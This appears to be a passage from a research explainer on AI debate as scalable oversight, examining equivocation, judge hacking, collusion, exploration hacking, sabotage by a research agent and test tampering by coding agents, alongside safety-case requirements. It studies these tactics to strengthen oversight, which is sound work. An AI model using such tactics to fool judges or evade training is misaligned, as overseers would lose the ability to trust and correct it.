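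This is one reason why a fall in judge hacking does not show that equivocation fell. If the proposer seldom equivocated in either condition, the improvement in MCC must have come almost entirely from other tactics. MCC could even improve while equivocation fooled the judge more often. Suppose that without a critic the judge wrongly accepts 270 solutions, 250 because the proposer impersonates the judge and 20 because it equivocates. With a critic, the judge wrongly accepts 100, 60 because of unjustified shortcuts and 40 because of equivocation. Wrong acceptances have then fallen by almost two thirds, even though successful equivocations have doubled.

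Short training runs might also end before equivocation becomes worthwhile. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, the proposer more readily learned to persuade the judge than to do mathematics that carried over to new problems. They suggest that a judge may have the same weaknesses on every problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. Impersonating the judge works on almost any problem, but an equivocation has to use the words of a particular argument. The proposer may therefore learn the general tricks first and equivocate only when those stop working.

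A count of equivocations would also have to separate the proposer's from the critic's. Kenton and colleagues plan to discard the critic after training and give users only the proposer's first answer. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues the case whatever the truth, and accept that it may lie if this leads to better solutions. On that view, an equivocating critic is tolerable as long as it doesn't spoil the proposer's training. It might even help, if the proposer learns from the critic's quibbles to define its terms. For users, the most important count would be how often the proposer's first answers rest on a double meaning, including answers that are correct.

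## How researchers assess the gap between theory and training

In theory, cross-examination defeats equivocation, and training with a critic has made models more accurate at mathematics. But the theory predicts how training will affect equivocation only if several conditions all hold. The table lists each condition with the most directly relevant evidence already described.

| Condition | If it fails | Closest evidence so far |
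|---|---|---|
| An honest debater can find the change of meaning | Opponents expose few equivocations (x is low) | Arnesen and colleagues saw little sign that refutations affected verdicts |
| The protocol lets the debater prove it | A dishonest debater reinterprets its words under attack | OpenAI's human debates, reported without figures |
| The judge recognises the proof | Exposures do not change verdicts (a is low) | Some judges in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* stopped checking claims |
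| The reward favours somewhat more honest play | Debaters have no path from dishonesty to honesty | The critic trained by Kenton and colleagues gained reward by quibbling |
| Training comes close to equilibrium | Debaters settle into habits that a better opponent would punish | Both roles in the same experiment stopped improving, for unknown reasons |
| The behaviour carries over to questions with no checkable answer | Debaters are honest on mathematics and misleading elsewhere | None, since researchers trained on questions with known answers |

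### What a developer would have to show

The alignment safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues contains the fullest list of these gaps. A safety case is a structured argument that a particular system is safe for a particular use. Their sketch is about an imagined AI agent that does AI research for the company that built it, inside a data centre with no outside connection. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a research paper, then the company resets the data centre. The main danger they consider is that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by faking results.

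The developer has to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to equilibrium.
2. At such an equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. That fraction stays small while the agent is in use.
4. So few errors cannot cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make this argument convincingly, though they hope better techniques will change that.

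Equivocation threatens the second claim differently from obfuscated arguments. To defend this claim, the developer compares debate with M, an imaginary process that follows every possible line of argument and counterargument and has a judge settle each line at its end. M is far too large to run. The developer argues that a debate, which follows only one line, gives nearly the same answers as M, and that M's answers are mostly true. Obfuscated arguments undermine the first step because M would eventually reach the false claim that the debaters cannot find, whereas equivocation undermines the second because M itself can get the answer wrong.

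Suppose the agent reports that a new training method makes a model safe to leave unsupervised, and supports this with two subclaims. The first is that the method removes deception, because the trained model made no false statements on a test. The second is that a model without deception needs no supervision, which is plausible only if "deception" covers every way of misleading people. If judges see only the end of each branch of the argument, they may accept both subclaims. Buhl and colleagues list this as a possible flaw in M, noting that a debater might make an invalid argument look valid by defining a term differently in different subclaims.

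More training would not fix this flaw, because debaters at a perfect equilibrium would still reproduce M's answer, including the mistake. Fixing it requires changing the protocol.

### Finding the change of meaning and proving it

Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote both the 2018 proposal and the safety case, says the newer protocols require what he calls A-provability, which means that the first debater knows how to answer the claims in its own argument correctly. Buhl and colleagues doubt that this will always be possible. They think some truths may be knowable only through intuition built from many past examples, especially in AI research, where experts may struggle to justify their taste in experiments step by step. An honest debater could have the same trouble with equivocation if it sensed that a word's meaning had shifted but could not state the two meanings.

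The experiments so far are poorly suited to measuring this ability. Irving comments that later oversight experiments have been too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments, and hopes for new datasets and more experiments with people. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of problems and solutions with notes on where the reasoning goes wrong, makes a related criticism of earlier tests of debate. Without such notes, researchers may see that a judge rejected a wrong solution but not whether the critic found the error or merely sounded confident. To measure this ability, they would need arguments in which they already knew where a word changed its meaning.

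A debater that has found the change must then prove it. Buhl and colleagues write that cross-examination punishes debaters for inconsistency between subclaims at the same level of an argument, and that prover-estimator debate, the protocol in their safety case, does not. They hope a future protocol can combine the two. But in 2020 Barnes and colleagues suspected that the game with cross-examination has no equilibrium. The safety case starts from the claim that training has reached an equilibrium, so a developer would need a new proof that the combined game has one that training could find.

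None of the training experiments described in the previous two sections let a debater question an earlier copy of its opponent. This form of cross-examination is the main theoretical remedy for equivocation, and it appears to be untested in training, so the experiments don't show that it fails. For example, the critic's quibbles about wording in the Google DeepMind experiment are not evidence against cross-examination, because that format did not include it.

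Without much redesign, a developer could let the critic question a copy of the proposer saved just after it wrote the solution. In two-turn debates, this would mainly clarify the solution. It would matter more in debates where the proposer replies to the critic, because the copy would be saved before that reply. Comparing training runs with and without the saved copy would directly test whether it reduces equivocation, provided that someone also counted the equivocations.

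### Whether the judge recognises the proof

Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be among the hardest parts of the safety case to secure. People cannot judge every debate in a large training run, so a model has to imitate their judgements. The developer then has to show that the human judgements have no large systematic errors and that the model adds none. Random errors matter less because they should cancel out over many debates.

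*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) states the requirement formally. It represents the human judge as a function H that takes a question and returns a probability for each possible answer, because people do not always give the same answer. The process M can query H but cannot inspect how it works. The claim to prove is that M(H), the process using these fallible judgements, is safe. M can overcome random noise by querying H enough times, but M(H) must also be safe when H is systematically wrong.

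Adding judges helps only if each judge is more likely than not to accept a correct exposure of equivocation. If each has a 70% chance of accepting it, a majority of 11 independent judges will do so about 92% of the time. But a subtler double meaning may lower each judge's chance to 40%, and then the majority accepts the exposure only about 25% of the time, so adding judges makes the wrong verdict more likely.

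It's also hard to say how much systematic error is tolerable. Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, asked in a comment on Irving's post how anyone would choose ε, the allowed error. Buhl and colleagues list the same difficulty and suggest testing judges in trial debates on subjects such as mathematics, where researchers can compare verdicts with the truth. They accept that the results might not hold for other subjects.

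There is some evidence that earlier tests overstated how well human judges can assess models' work. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) warn that people's biases can cause systematic errors when they check the work of more capable models. They also reanalysed earlier work in which simple oversight methods seemed to succeed, and they attribute part of that success to knowledge that the human evaluators had and the models lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. In the iceberg debate, a judge who already knows that the water level will stay the same can reject the argument without noticing the double meaning, while a judge who doesn't know this has to follow an explanation of the double meaning.

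The judge's average performance with untrained debaters may also be a poor guide to its performance after training. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that optimisation concentrates an AI system's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. For equivocation, this means that *a* can change with training, because it depends on which double meanings the debaters use. Suppose judges accept 90% of exposures of one kind of double meaning and 40% of another. If untrained debaters used both equally, a study would measure *a* at 65%. Debaters trained to win would use the second kind more often, and *a* would fall towards 40%.

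*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which compares models of different general ability as debaters and as judges, is more encouraging. Debaters' results stayed flat as they became more capable, as one would expect when both sides improve together, while more capable judges did better. The researchers think this suggests that a specialised judge might cope with very persuasive debaters. However, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that in the same study, every oversight method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger, although debate did best for a given gap in ability.

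Buhl and colleagues propose changing the rules to let debaters block claims on which people are likely to be biased. An honest debater might use this to exclude an ambiguous word, but a dishonest one might exclude a true claim that hurts their case, so the rule would need testing with both. The UK AI Security Institute, where Buhl and several co-authors worked, considers the wider problem unsolved and has invited outside researchers to study how people judge debates and other assisted evaluations.

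### Rewarding a debater for being a little more honest

Barnes and colleagues worried that a judge who reliably prefers only perfect honesty would give debaters no reason to improve gradually. A reader of their report offered a partial answer. If both debaters lie and the first one caught loses, the one who lies less often tends to last longer. For example, if one debater lies in 20% of rounds, the other lies in 10%, and every lie is caught at once, the debater who lies less wins about 69% of debates, excluding those in which both are caught in the same round.

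That answer assumes that opponents and judges catch lies. Let G be the amount by which a successful equivocation raises a debater's chance of winning, and let L be the amount by which a defused one lowers it. With x and *a* as before, equivocating pays on average when

(1 − xa)G > xaL, or equivalently xa < G / (G + L).

If G and L are equal, opponents and judges together have to counter more than half of all equivocations before the reward discourages equivocation. In the invented case in the first section, xa rose from 0.35 to 0.56, passing the threshold of 0.5. Equivocation had become more common by then, but further training under those conditions would start to reduce it.

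A debater who is losing anyway risks less by equivocating. If an experimenter has told it to defend a weak answer, G might be 0.5 and L only 0.1, and equivocating would be worthwhile unless opponents and judges defused at least 83% of attempts. Letting debaters choose their own answers reduces this incentive, because they can pick the better one. The incentive remains for a critic like the one in the Google DeepMind experiment, which had almost nothing to lose (L close to zero) by quibbling about a correct solution.

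Julian Michael pointed out a related gap in *Empirical Progress on Debate*. When both debaters are wrong, the judge still has to favour one of them, and researchers have hardly studied which choice would make the model more accurate. He expected the problem to be solvable, but with far more human feedback and computing power than debate research had received by 2024. He compared the investment needed to what companies already spend on training models from human ratings.

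### Coming close to equilibrium

To show that training has reached equilibrium, Buhl and colleagues would first need a proof that an equilibrium exists for debaters with realistic computing power. They would then have to show that training has converged and that it has converged to an equilibrium, because a debater can reach a point where no small change to its strategy helps even though a very different strategy would do much better.

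They acknowledge that their evidence for the last step is weak. A computer can quickly solve games in which one player moves first, the other responds, and a table can list every possible move. Natural-language debates are not like this, and it is unclear whether ordinary training would find the solution in a reasonable time.

Some researchers guess that the main obstacle will be exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying strategies that would earn high reward so that training cannot reinforce them. For instance, a debater might never use a good counterargument that it does not want people to know about. If two copies of a model both declined to expose double meanings, equivocation would keep earning reward for both, and their rewards could level off as if they had reached equilibrium.

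One check researchers have suggested is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that the earlier training did not miss a strong reply. Researchers could use the same check for equivocation by training a critic against a frozen proposer and rewarding the critic for exposing shifts in meaning. A negative result would still be hard to interpret, because the critic might lack the skill to expose a shift, or might expose one without convincing the judge.

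Kenton and colleagues accept that debate gives an accurate signal only if both models try as hard as they can to win. Two models that were already misaligned could cooperate to fool the judge. They therefore propose starting with models that do not yet collude and training them so that colluding never becomes worthwhile. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* also names collusion as a risk with advanced debaters, but does not study it. The steady competition in the Google DeepMind experiment suggests that its debaters were generally not colluding. However, both debaters could still miss the same equivocation and leave it unchallenged without intending to cooperate.

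### Questions with no checkable answer

Researchers usually test debate on questions that an expert can answer and the judge cannot. Michael calls this sandwiching, because the judge's ability lies below the expert's and the experimenters can see whether debate closes the gap. The method is useful for finding faults in a protocol, but debate is meant to supervise answers that no expert can check. Michael also listed the lack of positive results in Google DeepMind's earlier tests on questions without a hidden text as a remaining gap.

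Buhl and colleagues try to avoid relying on habits learned in earlier training. In their plan, debates continue while the agent works, and the company keeps retraining the agent on the results. Before anyone uses a finished paper, a version of the model trained as a checker debates the paper several times, and the company accepts it only if it passes every time.

Suppose a false paper has a 20% chance of passing one debate. If the debates are independent, it has about a one in ten million chance of passing ten. But if it passes because of a double meaning that the judge always misses, it passes all ten. Buhl and colleagues concede that a question such as "are there untrue claims in this paper?" may let through statements that are true but misleading. They hope that debating the agent's individual actions as it works will catch some of these. They also define honesty as giving correct answers,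 so an equivocation in support of a true conclusion would not count against the agent.

Bowkis and colleagues are more pessimistic about using AI agents for alignment research. Much of that research consists of what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear success criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that debate may not work on these tasks because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence. For example, ten tests that all rate a model "honest" provide much weaker evidence than they appear to if they all use the same narrow definition of honesty. A debate that examines one test at a time could miss both this shared weakness and the shift from the narrow definition to a broad conclusion.

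Kenton and colleagues chose mathematics because they could measure accuracy against known answers, and they want to move on to fuzzy tasks. They suggest that a more powerful judge kept out of training could serve as the standard for accuracy in those tasks. This would probably reveal crude judge hacking, but it would be less reliable for detecting equivocation, because a stronger model from the same family may miss the same double meaning as the training judge.

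Michael doubts that success on factual questions would extend to questions of value. Some people argue that debate produces truthful models and that a truthful model can tell us the right thing to do, which he calls a motte-and-bailey. The defensible claim is that debate can lead to any conclusion that a sufficiently thoughtful and dedicated person would reach, while the more ambitious one is that it can tell users what they really want, which the judge has no reliable way to know. Users may word a request badly, or later decide that they didn't want what they asked for. Cross-examination can establish what a debater means, but this doesn't help when the user is unsure what their own request means.

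### Can repairs keep up with new tactics?

In August 2026, Irving and the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about scalable oversight at the ILIAD III conference. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), published on the forum LessWrong, Yudkowsky began by suggesting that current human institutions, or anything close to them, cannot align AI systems far more capable than people. Irving, by then chief scientist of the organisation Resolution, signalled strong disagreement.

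The optimistic case for debate starts from researchers' record of fixing its problems. OpenAI's researchers added structured rounds to counter evasion and cross-examination to counter equivocation. Later researchers designed protocols to deal with obfuscated arguments, and Buhl and colleagues noticed that one of those protocols no longer protected against shifting definitions. Researchers found all of these problems on paper or in small experiments, before anyone relied on debate to supervise a powerful system.

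A sceptic can read the same history as a series of new tactics, each appearing once a repair had blocked an older one. The repairs also depended on people noticing that something had gone wrong, which was easy in the physics debates because the researchers knew the right answers and had often played the dishonest side themselves. Bowkis and colleagues give reason to think that noticing will be much harder when a model's remaining errors are the ones reviewers tend to miss. Kenton and colleagues would keep people in the process to write the rules, audit the results and revise the protocol. Audits on mathematics can find tactics that also work elsewhere, but tactics that depend on vague words may rarely appear in mathematics.

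Sceptics also worry that training rewards persuasion. Christiano and Wiblin (2026) report in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and that no available fix is reliable yet. A debater penalised for obvious equivocation might likewise learn to equivocate more subtly.

Kenton and colleagues share part of this concern. They suspect that a model trained hard against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find and exploit that source's flaws unless something prevents it. They reply that an opponent can prevent this because it learns too, whereas a fixed penalty stays the same while the model works around it. As the proposer finds subtler tricks, the critic gets practice at exposing them. The results on mathematics support this for some kinds of judge hacking, but the judge in those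 experiments did not learn, and the critic found flaws in it too.

Kenton and colleagues tolerate a critic that lies, since users see only the proposer's answers. But the same model plays both roles. They also warn that rewarding an AI system for getting around its users' intentions could teach it more generally that the ends justify the means. If a coding agent can learn this by tampering with its tests, a critic might also learn it by winning with quibbles. The proposer remained accurate in their experiment, which suggests that the critic's habits did not make its solutions worse, though measuring accuracy would not reveal equivocation in support of right answers.
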